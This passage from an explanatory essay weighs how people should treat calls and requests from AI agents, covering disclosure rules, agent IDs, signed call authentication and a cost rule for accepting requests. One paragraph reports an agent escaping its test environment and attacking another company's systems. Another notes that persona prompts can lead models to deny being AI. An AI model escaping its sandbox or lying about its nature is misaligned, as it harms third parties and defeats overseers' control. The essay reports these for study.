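This objection holds for criminals who run their own software. Someone who downloads a freely available model, removes its safeguards and rings from abroad can ignore the AI Act. But if a criminal rents a commercial calling service, the company selling it has to build in disclosure. Gausen and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that the criminal must then either risk a victim asking whether the caller is an AI or put effort into suppressing the answer. At present that effort is small, because a short instruction is often enough. It would grow if developers made disclosure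 harder to switch off.

The objection also leaves out legitimate companies that would rather not say they use AI. A sales firm or a debt collector may find that people stay on the line longer if they think the caller is a friendly person. Such a firm has an address and a bank account, and a regulator can fine it or the provider of its agent. The duty to disclose probably changes these firms' behaviour the most.

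When honest agents comply with a duty to disclose, concealment also becomes stronger evidence of a scam. Suppose that AI agents make 100 calls, 90 for honest principals and 10 for scammers. Without the duty, the agents conceal that they are AI in 45 of the honest calls and all 10 of the scam calls. A recipient who discovers that a caller is a concealed AI has found a scammer in 10 cases out of 55, or 18%. Now suppose that the duty cuts the number of honest calls with concealment to 5, while the scammers' agents still conceal that they are AI in all 10 of theirs. The recipient who makes the same discovery has then found a scammer in 10 cases out of 15, or 67%.

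However, the recipient first has to discover that the caller is an AI. Suppose that people in the town also make 100 honest calls themselves, and that the recipient can't tell a good synthetic voice from a human one. Without the duty, 10 of the 155 callers who give no notice (6%) are scammers. With it, 10 of 115 (9%) are, so the recipient learns almost nothing from the silence. The duty therefore protects recipients much better if they can often detect an AI by listening or asking.

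Scammers may also comply. If half of their agents in the town admit to being AI, 5 of the 90 calls that open with a notice are scams, so the notice does not prove that a caller is honest.

A false answer to a direct question is stronger evidence of fraud than a missing notice. The recipient may have missed a notice by picking up late or not listening, but "No, I'm a person" is much harder to explain innocently. Still, an honest company may have given its agent a persona without realising that this can make a model deny being an AI. The recipient would still be right to end the call, but not to conclude that the courier is a fraud. Hanging up does little harm if the recipient can arrange the delivery by ringing the courier on a known number.

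### What a truthful notice leaves out

A delivery call can truthfully open with "This is an AI assistant calling about your parcel" whether the courier or a scammer sent the agent. A recipient who refuses only agents that hide that they are AI would still hear the scammer's request for a card number.

The same gap makes the duty hard to enforce. A householder who catches an agent lying has the right to complain under the AI Act, but the authority can fine somebody only if it can find out who made or ran the agent. If the caller gave a false company name and spoofed its number, the authority may be unable to do so.

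Both the EU guidelines and the American robocall rules would have the caller say whom it is calling for, but a spoken name doesn't prove who that is. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives an example of good disclosure that uses digital wallets, which could hold electronic proof of an agent's identity and of what it is allowed to do. But the Commission asks for an agent's AI identity to be verifiable only "to the extent feasible".

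## The case for identifying who is behind the agent

A householder who has paid a false redelivery charge cannot recover the money from an AI agent, because agents are not legal entities (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*). A court can act only against a person or organisation connected with the agent. If the agent says only "I'm an AI assistant", the householder knows that somebody must be behind the call, but not whom to complain to.

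The team compares agents to cars. A number plate doesn't tell passers-by who is driving, but the police can look it up. People who hold the third view may therefore accept an agent that gives the recipient no name, as long as somebody can find its principal if the call does harm. Such an agent is still unidentified to the recipient. Traceability deters scammers and helps victims afterwards, while identification helps the recipient decide what to do during the call.

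Tracing can deter scammers even if it rarely succeeds. In the earlier invented example, the scammer spent $500 on calls for each fraud that brought in $1,000, for a profit of $500. If being caught costs the scammer $30,000, tracing one successful fraud in 60 cancels the profit. If AI cuts the cost of calls to $50 per fraud, the profit rises to $950 and the authorities have to trace about one fraud in 32. More than 95% of recipients would have to refuse the calls to have the same effect. However, the calculation assumes that the authorities can reach the scammer and that the scammer has $30,000 to lose.

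### IDs for AI agents

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string that refers to the instance, and attributes, which are information about it such as the system's documentation, safety certificates and record of past incidents. The ID can also link to the agent that created the instance and to any agents the instance has created.

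The deployer, the company that runs the agent, would normally issue the ID. People who run agents on their own computers would need another issuer. The team suggests copying Let's Encrypt, a service that automated issuing security certificates to websites.

In a chat window, a person could read the ID by hovering over an icon. When an agent uses a website or a payment service, it would send the ID with its request so that the service's software could read it. Chan and colleagues expect that people's AI assistants may one day inspect IDs and turn away risky agents, much as browsers warn about websites without a valid certificate.

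People can't hover over an icon to see an agent's ID during a telephone call, so in the team's example of a phone scam, the ID goes to the telephone company. A user has one agent create several others, perhaps through different deployers, and uses them all to make scam calls. The telephone company records each agent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, the police follow the links between IDs back to the first agent and its user. The team concedes that the police might manage this anyway by tracing internet addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time. A scammer could also choose a deployer that issues no IDs, unless telephone companies refused to connect agents without them.

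The basic ID that the team tentatively recommends omits the principal's name, and the team would attach a user's identity only where the stakes are high. A restaurant that read a basic ID would learn which system was calling and whether it had caused trouble before, but not which diner wanted the table. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* addresses this gap with "identity binding", in which somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a good reason, such as a criminal investigation.

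Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. They want services to keep admitting agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on how many requests each can make.

### One signed authorisation, step by step

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The owner uses a private key to sign a message, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. If couriers and phone makers agreed on a system, the delivery call could work like this:

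1. The courier creates a pair of keys and sends the public one to a registrar that phones already trust. The registrar checks that the applicant really is the courier, then signs a certificate that ties the courier's name to the key.
2. The courier signs an authorisation for its agent, which has keys of its own. It permits the agent to arrange a delivery date for one parcel with one telephone number, until six o'clock on Friday. It does not permit the agent to take payments.
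3. The agent rings the householder, and its software sends the certificate, the authorisation and a request signed with the agent's key. The request includes the time and the number called, so a scammer who copies it can't use it on somebody else.
4. The householder's phone checks all three signatures and the expiry time, and asks whether anyone has revoked the certificate or the authorisation. If everything is in order, the screen shows the courier's name and the words "may arrange delivery only".
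5. If the agent begins asking for card numbers, the courier revokes its authorisation and phones stop accepting it. If a thief steals the courier's own key, the registrar revokes the certificate, which stops every agent that relies on it.

The householder would then have evidence of who the agent was acting for and what it was allowed to do, and could see that the courier hadn't authorised it to ask for a card number. The phone couldn't stop the householder from reading the number out anyway.

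Chan and colleagues name three attacks that such a system must withstand. An attacker may alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in the issuer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. The signatures protect against all three if everyone keeps their private keys safe. They don't help if the registrar certified an impostor in step 1, or if somebody hijacks the courier's agent, which keeps its valid credentials. A short expiry time limits how long an attacker can use those credentials.

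### Signed telephone calls

American telephone companies already sign many calls under STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards meant to deter caller ID spoofing. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains how it works. The company that puts a call on the network attaches a signed record containing its own name, the calling number and an attestation level, which is a grade of A, B or C. The recipient's telephone company checks the signature. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), decides which companies may sign, and 11 approved certification authorities issue the signing certificates, which must be renewed when they expire.

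TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) uses data from hundreds of telephone companies that use the firm's software. It reports that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share the firm has seen.

| Level | What the signing company asserts | Share of calls received | Robocalls at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
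| B | It put the call on the network and knows its customer, but has not verified the link to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, as when it passes on a call from abroad, or cannot meet the tests for A or B | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The three shares add up to 47.5%, and TransNexus does not account for the other signed calls. The A-level share has risen from the 30.1% reported in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. But the system works only on internet-based networks, so a call that passes through older equipment can arrive without a usable signature.

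Robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls in August, so an A-level call was half as likely as the average call to be a robocall. But an A means only that a telephone company vouches for its customer's right to use the number. A scammer who rents a number under a real account can legitimately get an A. The grade also doesn't show whether the caller is an AI or what its principal has allowed it to do.

Some telephone companies also award the grade wrongly. The caller's own company chooses the grade, and the standards let that company decide what counts as a right to use a number. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that used a fake voice of then-president Joe Biden. It also cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had an A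 or a B. According to another filing, from the firm Numeracle, 48% of illegal calls carry an A. This is compatible with the low robocall rate in the table, because there are so many legitimate A-level calls that even a large number of illegal ones can be a small share of the total.

The grade is therefore weak evidence for the householder. The signature is more useful to investigators because it identifies the company that let the call onto the network. Johnson (2026) reported in *The FCC wants consumers to rate their telecom's anti-robocall protections* that on 2 September the FCC removed 14 telephone companies from the database of those that may connect to American networks. Other companies then had two days to block their traffic. STI-GA (2026) reported that in 2025, after FCC orders, many companies joined the list of those allowed to sign calls and many left it.

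A scammer whose telephone company loses access to the phone network can move to another company, but moving costs money. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Strengthen 'Know Your Upstream Provider'* (2026) reports that Americans received more than 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts last year and lost nearly $2 billion to them. That is less than 7 cents per contact, so even a small added cost could make many campaigns unprofitable. Raoul is one of 49 attorneys general who want telephone companies to vet more strictly the companies that send them calls.

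The FCC proposed in May to write the three levels into its rules and to require companies to meet its know-your-customer requirements before they award an A or a B. It also wants wider use of delegate certificates, which let the company that assigned a number confirm that a caller may use it. These certificates resemble the courier's authorisation in step 2 but cover only the use of the number. According to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*, the agency has since tightened the conditions for giving internet telephone companies direct access to American numbers.

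### What the person who answers can see

The signed record goes to the recipient's telephone company, which can use it to decide whether to block a call or label it as spam. People receiving calls may see only a number and perhaps a label. In October 2025 the FCC acknowledged that call authentication "often does not let them know who is calling", and proposed that telephone companies give customers an accurate caller name. A company that tells customers a call has an A-level attestation would also have to show them a verified name.

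A verified name would help the householder in the delivery call, because a scammer could no longer simply claim to be the courier. But the name would not show whether the courier had told its agent to take card numbers, and it might make people less careful about the request. A restaurant would also benefit, because a reliable A-level attestation would make the diner's number on a Call for Me call better evidence of who sent the agent.

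A person can independently check who is behind an agent by calling the number on last month's delivery card. This manual check does most of what software would do with a signed authorisation, but it relies on that number instead of a registrar's certificate. It works even if the first call had no signature.

### Signed requests to websites

Websites can check signatures more easily because software handles every request. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes a protocol in which a company's bot signs each request with a private key. The company publishes the matching public key at a fixed place on its web domain, where the website can fetch it. Without a signature, the website has to rely on the service name the bot provides.

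*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) is a technical draft by Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google. Cloudflare runs a network that many websites use for delivery and security. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has taken up the draft but has not yet made it a standard.

On the telephone, one company vouches for another party's right to a number, whereas with Web Bot Auth the agent's operator vouches for itself by showing that it controls a domain. This makes it easier for small operators to take part, but a website learns very little from an unknown domain's valid signature.

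Web Bot Auth also doesn't reveal the user. If 10,000 people send the same shopping agent to a shop, every request can carry the same company's signature. Cloudflare complains in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that websites see these agents but can no longer see the people behind them. A "Hashed User ID", a scrambled code that stands for one account, partly solves this. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that websites can now use it to act against a single account behind a shared agent. The shop could block one abusive customer without blocking the other 9,999, which the Korean carriers could not do when Pickle called.

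A known operator may still behave badly. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced that the company would keep checking whether the bots it had verified obeyed websites' stated preferences and slowed down when told they were sending too many requests. These measures, like Coupang's advance approval of agents, don't show what the customer authorised.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

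In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could see the attack but not who was responsible, while OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in its own test. The companies learned that these were the same incident only when their investigations connected. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) use the case in *Who Owns This Agent?* to show that victims see what an agent does, and the company that hosts its model (the vendor) knows which account is paying, but neither can easily match the agent's actions to the account.

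One way to trace an agent to an account is to plant a signal in something the agent will read or hear, then ask the vendor to look for it. Suppose the police want to trace a scammer's delivery agent. An officer poses as a householder and mentions an invented reference code during the call. The police note the time and send the code to the vendor, which searches the sessions active within a few minutes of that time. If a session contains the code, the vendor can identify the account behind it.

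A careful scammer could defeat this by having other software reword everything before it reaches the vendor's model. The team also tested signals that survive rewording, such as a speaker's mood, topic or habits of speech. A single trait is not enough to identify someone, since many people are angry on the telephone, so the investigators secretly choose several traits from a long list and the vendor looks for sessions that contain enough of them.

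The team tested this on synthetic 12-message conversations, using a list of 30 traits. When five traits were planted and the vendor had to find at least three, the method identified 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the unmarked ones. General rewording cut the success rate to 83.1%, and rewriting by a scammer who knew the list and changed every trait on it cut the rate to 19.2%.

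Planting more traits makes evasion harder. With nine traits, the same targeted rewriting lowered recovery only from 100% to 84.7%. It also more than doubled the length of the messages and removed 27% of the numbers in them, which is a serious problem for an agent trying to collect card numbers. A scammer could instead drop every conversation that contained a suspicious number of listed traits, but at a strict setting this meant abandoning 84% of ordinary conversations.

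Even with a false-match rate of only 1.5%, about 150 innocent sessions would match if a vendor had 10,000 active during the search. The strict setting reduces the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 sessions, but misses 21% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat a match as a lead for investigators, and want only authorised bodies to be able to request a search.

The method does not cover scammers who run a model on their own machines, and it works only if vendors keep records and cooperate. Investigators have to reach the agent while it is still active, and if it only makes outgoing calls, they must guess who it will call next. The conversation tests used written messages, so they do not show how well the traits can be detected over a phone line and through speech recognition. Even a correct match identifies only an account, which a criminal may have opened with stolen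 details.

### Privacy, exclusion and control by issuers

Some people have good reasons to stay anonymous. Someone might have an agent ring several clinics to ask what an HIV test costs, and a whistleblower might use one to contact a journalist. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowing and endanger people whose details leak. Chan and colleagues warn that even an ID without a name could let companies track an agent across services, as cookies track people across websites, and that a government could force a deployer to reveal whose agent it was.

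An intermediary that keeps the name secret partly answers this objection, because the clinic would learn only that a real person was responsible for the call. But the intermediary's records could still leak, or a government could seize them. Rescorla and Barnes (2026) go further in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, describing a system that would let websites distinguish wanted from unwanted bots, and limit their traffic, without tying a request to a particular sender. That would help a website prevent overload, but not a householder who had paid a false courier and needed somebody to pursue. It seems reasonable to let an agent ask a clinic about prices anonymously but to require a traceable principal behind an agent that asks for money.

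Identification can also exclude honest callers. A company that passes on a call from abroad must grade it C if the company has no relationship with the caller, however respectable the caller is. The FCC also cites a concern from Convo, which relays calls for deaf people, that its users' calls may receive a C and be blocked or marked as spam. Someone who refused every C-level call would turn away about 12 calls that were not robocalls for every robocall, based on TransNexus' August figures. Cheap, automatic certificates would help small businesses and people who run their own agents, but scammers could also get them easily unless the issuer checked applicants more carefully, which costs money.

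The companies that issue or check credentials gain power over who may use agents. Cloudflare and Google employees are writing the Web Bot Auth draft, and Google also sells agents. In June, *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) reported that Google, Shopify and browser makers were backing another Cloudflare protocol, for trust in AI agents on Cloudflare's own network. Shared standards let other companies issue and check credentials too, but a small developer may still have little choice if most of the websites its users want rely on the same gatekeeper.

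Issuers can also be careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Telephone signing may have a similar weakness. FCC staff have heard that some certification authorities issue a disproportionate share of the certificates used to sign wrongly graded calls, but the FCC said in May that it knew of none that the Governance Authority had suspended or removed. The FCC has proposed requiring the Governance Authority to investigate suspect issuers and report on its enforcement every quarter. Under the proposal, companies could also appeal the Governance Authority's decisions to the FCC.

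## The case for judging the request and not the caller

Signatures, certificates and IDs help a recipient find out who is behind a call. People who hold the fourth view think recipients can usually manage without knowing. They judge a request by how much the recipient would lose if the contact were false, which is next to nothing when the caller asks for a shop's opening hours but may be a lot when it asks for a card number.

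On this view, a recipient should judge each request in a call on its own. The householder in the delivery call can agree to Thursday, because the worst likely result is a morning spent waiting for nothing. They should decide separately whether to give the card number.

### What the authorities advise

Much official advice on phone fraud already focuses on the request rather than the caller. *How to spot phone fraud*, from the British government's Stop! Think Fraud campaign, lists five warning signs. Four concern what the caller wants: personal or financial information, a one-time passcode or PIN, remote access to a computer, or a payment. The fifth is an attempt to rush or panic anyone who asks for proof. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, tells people not to share account details or verification codes "no matter who says they're calling".

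When a call might be genuine, the FTC recommends that the recipient ask which company is calling and what the problem is, then hang up and contact the company through its official app or website, or the number on a bank card or recent statement. Take Five's *Courier fraud*, from another British campaign, points out that a genuine organisation won't mind such a check. The advice has not changed for AI-made calls. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) recommends using a phone number or app the recipient already trusts.

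British bank customers can call their bank without finding their card. Stop Scams UK's *Stop, Hang Up, Call 159* describes a short phone number, launched in 2021, that connects callers to any of 27 banking brands. People have called it more than a million times, but no equivalent exists for couriers.

### The cost rule

A simple calculation shows when to accept, refuse or check a request. Let p be the chance that the contact is fraudulent, B the recipient's benefit if it is genuine, and L the loss if it is not.

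Accepting is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, and refusing is worth 0. Accepting is therefore better than refusing when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which rearranges to:

p < B / (B + L)

Suppose that a check costs c and catches a share d of frauds. A recipient who checks still gets B from every genuine contact, loses L only to the frauds that the check misses, and bears the cost c every time. Checking is worth (1 − p)B − p(1 − d)L − c. It is better than accepting without a check when pdL is greater than c, which means the check prevents more loss on average than it costs.

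Suppose that in the delivery call, redelivery would save the householder a $20 trip to the depot, while a thief with the card number would take $2,000. Suppose also that one such call in 20 is fraudulent, and that ringing the courier's known number takes $2 worth of time and catches 95% of frauds.

- Accepting yields (0.95 × 20) − (0.05 × 2,000) = 19 − 100 = −$81.
- Refusing yields $0.
- Checking yields 19 − (0.05 × 0.05 × 2,000) − 2 = 19 − 5 − 2 = +$12.

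Accepting is a bad bet even though 19 callers in 20 are honest. If the householder had no way to check, accepting would make sense only if p, the share of callers who are dishonest, were below 20 / 2,020, or about 1%.

Now suppose someone asks a shop for its opening hours. If the other figures stay the same and L is only $5, the threshold rises to 20 / 25, or 80%. The assistant should answer even if three in four callers have bad intentions.

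| Request | L | Accept | Refuse | Check | Accepting beats refusing if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | $2,000 | −$81 | $0 | +$12 | 1% |
| Opening hours | $5 | +$18.75 | $0 | +$16.99 | 80% |

Doctors have used the same reasoning since Pauker and Kassirer worked it out in the 1970s and 1980s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes a threshold set by the benefit of treating the sick and the harm of treating the healthy. This is the rule above, with "genuine caller" in place of "disease" and "accept" in place of "treat". The medical model also has a middle range. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a doctor who does nothing if disease is unlikely, investigates if it is uncertain, and treats without a test if it is likely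 enough. With the delivery call's figures, the householder should accept if p is below about 0.1%, check if it is between 0.1% and 15%, and refuse if it is higher. Above 15%, the frauds that the check misses and the $2 spent on each check cost more than the genuine deliveries are worth.

The same loss can hurt some recipients more than others. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the harm by a personal weight. If losing $2,000 would leave a pensioner unable to pay the rent, the pensioner might give that loss a weight of five, which would lower the 1% threshold to 0.2%. Staff should also count customers' losses. A Korean carrier can reasonably tell any agent what its tariffs cost, but should not change a customer's tariff on the agent's word.

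Companies can make some decisions easier by promising never to make certain requests. Bank of Scotland promises in *Scam calls* that it will never call customers to tell them to move money to another account. No genuine call from the bank would ask for this, so B is zero and the customer can refuse without checking. Couriers could promise never to take card numbers by phone.

The rule also answers the main argument for refusing every unidentified agent, which was that refusal makes scam calls unprofitable. A scammer earns nothing from hearing when a shop closes, and still has to pay for the call. Refusing to give out a card number is enough to remove the income, unless the scammer can use the harmless answers later.

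Checking every contact would be too expensive. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that people who ignore security advice are often rational, because everyone spends time on precautions every day while few people become victims. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, a precaution that takes each user more than about one second a day wastes more time than the attack does. The same calculation applies to phone calls. People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025 (FTC, 2026), which is about $13 per American adult, or enough to pay for six $2 checks a year. Unreported losses would justify more checks, but hardly one for every unexpected call. People need some way to choose which calls to check, and they can use the size of the request because they can see it.

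### Why the number must not come from the caller

An independent check works because a scammer who controls the call doesn't control a phone number printed on a bank card months ago. Whoever answers that number can find out whether the company called and what it wanted. In the delivery example, 5 of every 100 calls are fraudulent, and on average only 0.25 of those 5 pass the check. Fraud therefore makes up about 0.3% of the calls that pass, which is below the 1% threshold.

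If the recipient checks by using a number the caller supplied, the scammer chooses who answers. An accomplice or a second AI agent will confirm the story every time, and so would a genuine courier, so the recipient learns nothing. In the formula, d is zero and checking yields −$83, which is the $81 loss from accepting plus $2 of wasted time. The recipient may also feel safe enough to agree to a larger request. The same applies to a link in a text message, or a recording that offers to connect the recipient to the fraud department.

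Calling a known number can still be unsafe on a landline. Report Fraud's *Courier fraud*, from the British police, describes criminals who encourage the victim to hang up and ring the bank but stay on the line themselves, so the victim dials the right number and is still talking to the same criminal. It recommends waiting five minutes or using another line. *Courier scams*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, recommends using a different phone and waiting at least 15 minutes.

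Searching online for the number is also risky. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) tells people to research the organisation's contact details before calling back, but the FTC warns against relying on the top search results, because scammers buy advertisements that put their own numbers there. It is safer to use the number on a card or bill, or in an app already on the phone.

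### Code words

Relatives can protect themselves against faked voices by agreeing on a secret word that a caller must give before anyone sends money. Click2Houston's *FBI warns of AI voice cloning scam that mimics loved ones* (2026) describes a mother who heard what sounded exactly like her daughter pleading for help. She sent $5,000 and never got it back. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. It concludes that people should treat any voice or image as possibly fake until they have verified it.

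The FBI and Stop! Think Fraud both recommend code words, and so does a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion, according to Arshad's *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (2026). In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers staged scam calls with cloned voices and trusted numbers for seven pairs of relatives or friends, who could think of no immediate defence other than code words. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and low-vision people, describes a family that agreed on code words after fake emergency calls reached older people they knew. An older adult interviewed for *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) asked the caller a family question that an outsider couldn't answer.

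A daughter who has just crashed a car may forget the code word, though. Stop! Think Fraud advises hanging up at once on a supposed relative who can't give it, which could leave her without help. A scammer may also have learned the word, perhaps by first ringing the daughter in a copy of her mother's voice. An expert quoted by Michigan Public (2024) recommends asking for the word and then ringing the relative's real number anyway. This covers both problems, but it means making a second call even when the caller gives the right word.

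Code words also work badly with honest AI agents. If Google's assistant starts calling its users' relatives, it can pass the test only if the user has given it the word. The word would then be in a company's software, but Stop! Think Fraud says never to share it outside family and close friends.

*CallShield* (2026) proposes a technical version. Two people, or a customer and a bank, store a shared secret on their phones in advance. The caller's phone then sends a code computed from the secret over the call's ordinary audio channel, and the recipient's phone checks it. Nobody has to remember the secret or say it aloud. But the code proves only that the right device is calling, so a thief with the daughter's unlocked phone might pass.

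### Unknown odds, panic and emergencies

Nobody who picks up a phone knows p, and few people know L. Herley complained in 2009 of a "real scarcity of data on the frequency and severity of attacks", and current figures help little. The Star-Telegram says the FTC's $3.5 billion came from more than one million imposter scam reports, so the average is at most $3,500 per report. Huffman cites FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses above $893 million. The average there is about $40,000 per complaint, mostly because of investment scams. Neither source shows what share of incoming calls are fraudulent.

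The rule works even when the householder knows little about how common fraud is. In the delivery example, checking is the best choice whether one call in 900 is fraudulent or one in seven. The householder only has to know that a card number is worth far more to a thief than a delivery date.

The FTC describes a caller whose story sends the recipient into a panic and who then offers to help. A panicked person is unlikely to estimate the probability of a scam, so people need to decide beforehand which requests they will refuse. A rule such as "I never give card numbers to people who ring me" doesn't require an estimate, though only trials of training can show whether people remember it under pressure.

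Small disclosures are a more serious weakness, because the loss from one answer may depend on what the scammer already knows. Bank of Scotland warns that fraudsters often collect details by email or text before they call, then use them to sound genuine. Suppose that five harmless-looking answers together raise the chance of a $2,000 fraud by ten percentage points. That adds $200 of expected loss, or $40 per answer. An answer that seemed to risk $5 then risks $45, and the threshold falls from 80% to 31%. A shop can still give its opening hours, which are already posted on the door. A householder has less reason to tell a stranger "I'm out until six", because answering brings little benefit to offset the risk.

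Another problem is that in an emergency, the recipient often has to take B from the caller's story. Suppose a parent believes that sending $5,000 at once would be worth $20,000 if the call were genuine. The threshold is then 20,000 / 25,000, or 80%, the same as for opening hours. A scammer can therefore make a large request look reasonable by inventing a serious enough disaster.

Checking is usually still the better choice. If nine such calls in ten are fraudulent, paying at once has an expected value of (0.1 × 20,000) − (0.9 × 5,000) = −$2,500. A check that catches 95% of the frauds raises this to $1,775, minus the cost of the check and any harm from the delay. A demand for bail money can normally wait ten minutes, though. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* notes that scammers always insist on immediate payment by wire transfer, cryptocurrency, payment app or gift card. Money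 sent in these ways is hard to recover, which also makes L larger.

The check sometimes fails because, as some of the older adults in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* pointed out, they might not be able to reach their relatives at once. A parent in that position can ring another relative, or the hospital or police station that the caller named, using a number from an independent source. If nobody can confirm the story and the delay really could be fatal, paying may be the better choice under the rule, despite a high chance of fraud.

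## The case against a general rule of refusal

The cost rule counts what the recipient stands to gain or lose, but a genuine caller who is turned away also loses something. Suppose a genuine booking earns a restaurant $10 and a false one costs it $10 by leaving a table empty. The restaurant should then take bookings from unidentified agents as long as fewer than half are false. If it also counts the $40 that the evening is worth to the diner, a genuine booking is worth $50 and the threshold rises to 50/60, or about 83%.

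People who hold the fifth view object to general refusal mainly because refusing an honest agent hurts a stranger, and the person who refuses rarely sees that loss. The loss remains even if, as supporters of the strictest view argue, each refusal protects other strangers by making scams less profitable. People can also stay open to an agent without doing everything it asks.

### People who find it hard to telephone

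Some deaf people, and some people whose speech strangers find hard to follow, use software to speak for them on the phone. The FCC proposed exempting these calls from the robocall rules, according to the Federal Register. Callers would not have to prove a disability, because the FCC thought demanding proof would be burdensome and might invade their privacy. The calls could not contain unsolicited advertising. The FCC thought there would be few such calls, mostly to friends and relatives already expecting to hear from the caller. It also asked whether scammers could abuse the exemption, and whether software that blocks AI voices would also block disabled callers.

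The exemption would protect these callers from lawsuits, but people could still refuse to talk to them. It may also not cover people who have an agent call for them. The FCC had in mind calls on which the disabled person is "present and communicating", for example by typing what the software reads aloud. A deaf customer who has Pickle call about a phone bill, and reads the summary afterwards, is probably not covered.

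A clerk who answers the phone may be unable to tell an AI agent from a person who speaks through software. A rule of refusing AI agents but accepting these people would therefore require the clerk to question callers about their disabilities, which the FCC wanted to avoid.

Other people also have trouble with phone calls. An agent could call a clinic for someone who has just moved to Seoul and speaks little Korean, or a dentist for someone who dreads the telephone and might otherwise put off the call for months. The FCC's exemption would cover only speech and hearing disabilities. The FCC has asked whether to include other disabilities, but speaking little Korean or English is not a disability. In both cases the receptionist spends a minute or two on the call, and the caller may get treatment they would otherwise have gone without.

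An online booking form would serve many of these callers just as well. A clinic that offers one can turn away agents on the phone without shutting anybody out, but a clinic that takes bookings only by phone cannot.

### Anonymous speech

In the United States, the law has long protected people who speak without giving their names. In 1960 the Supreme Court struck down a local ban on handbills that did not carry the name and address of the person issuing them. It noted that persecuted groups had often been able to criticise oppressive laws only anonymously. In 1995 it struck down a similar rule for campaign leaflets in Ohio.

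In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) argue that even a law that only requires bots to say they are bots could expose anonymous people. They imagine a Twitter account that keeps criticising a local politician. The politician suspects that it is an undeclared bot and complains to a prosecutor, who can investigate only by finding out who runs it. If a human runs the account, that person has to come forward to prove it, and there is no official way to prove you are human without also revealing who you are. When Lamo and Calo wrote, a suspect could still prove it by holding a conversation that no bot could manage, but this no longer works because current language models can hold such conversations too.

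Lamo and Calo also worry that once every bot carries a label, platforms could block all of them to save trouble, and foreign governments could block bots that criticised them without working out which accounts were automated. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* similarly warns that badly drafted labelling laws could suppress the speech of the people they are meant to protect.

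These arguments concern governments. The First Amendment does not stop a householder from hanging up, because a right to speak does not include a right to keep someone on the line. Lamo and Calo also do not oppose all disclosure rules. They suggest that lawmakers start with commercial bots, because courts protect commercial speech less strongly and a disclosure seldom spoils an advertisement. They want each rule to address a specific harm and to give people a way to show that they are human without giving their names. These arguments do not help the courier's agent, which is making a commercial call and does not need anonymity.

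If nearly everybody refuses to deal with unidentified agents, the effect can be much the same as a ban. Suppose a tenant who fears eviction has an agent phone the other flats in the building anonymously to ask whether they also have damp. If every neighbour refuses unidentified agents, the tenant reaches nobody. The neighbours would risk little by hearing what the call is about, although they would be wise not to tell an unknown caller what they think of the landlord.

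### What honest agents lose by disclosing that they are AI

Two experiments published in 2019 suggested that AI agents do much worse when they disclose that they are machines. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) analysed sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, whom a company had randomly assigned to human workers or chatbots. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When a chatbot disclosed that it was a machine before the conversation began, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

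*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated what people believed about a partner from what the partner was. In the study, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat the other. About half played against a bot and half against a human. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

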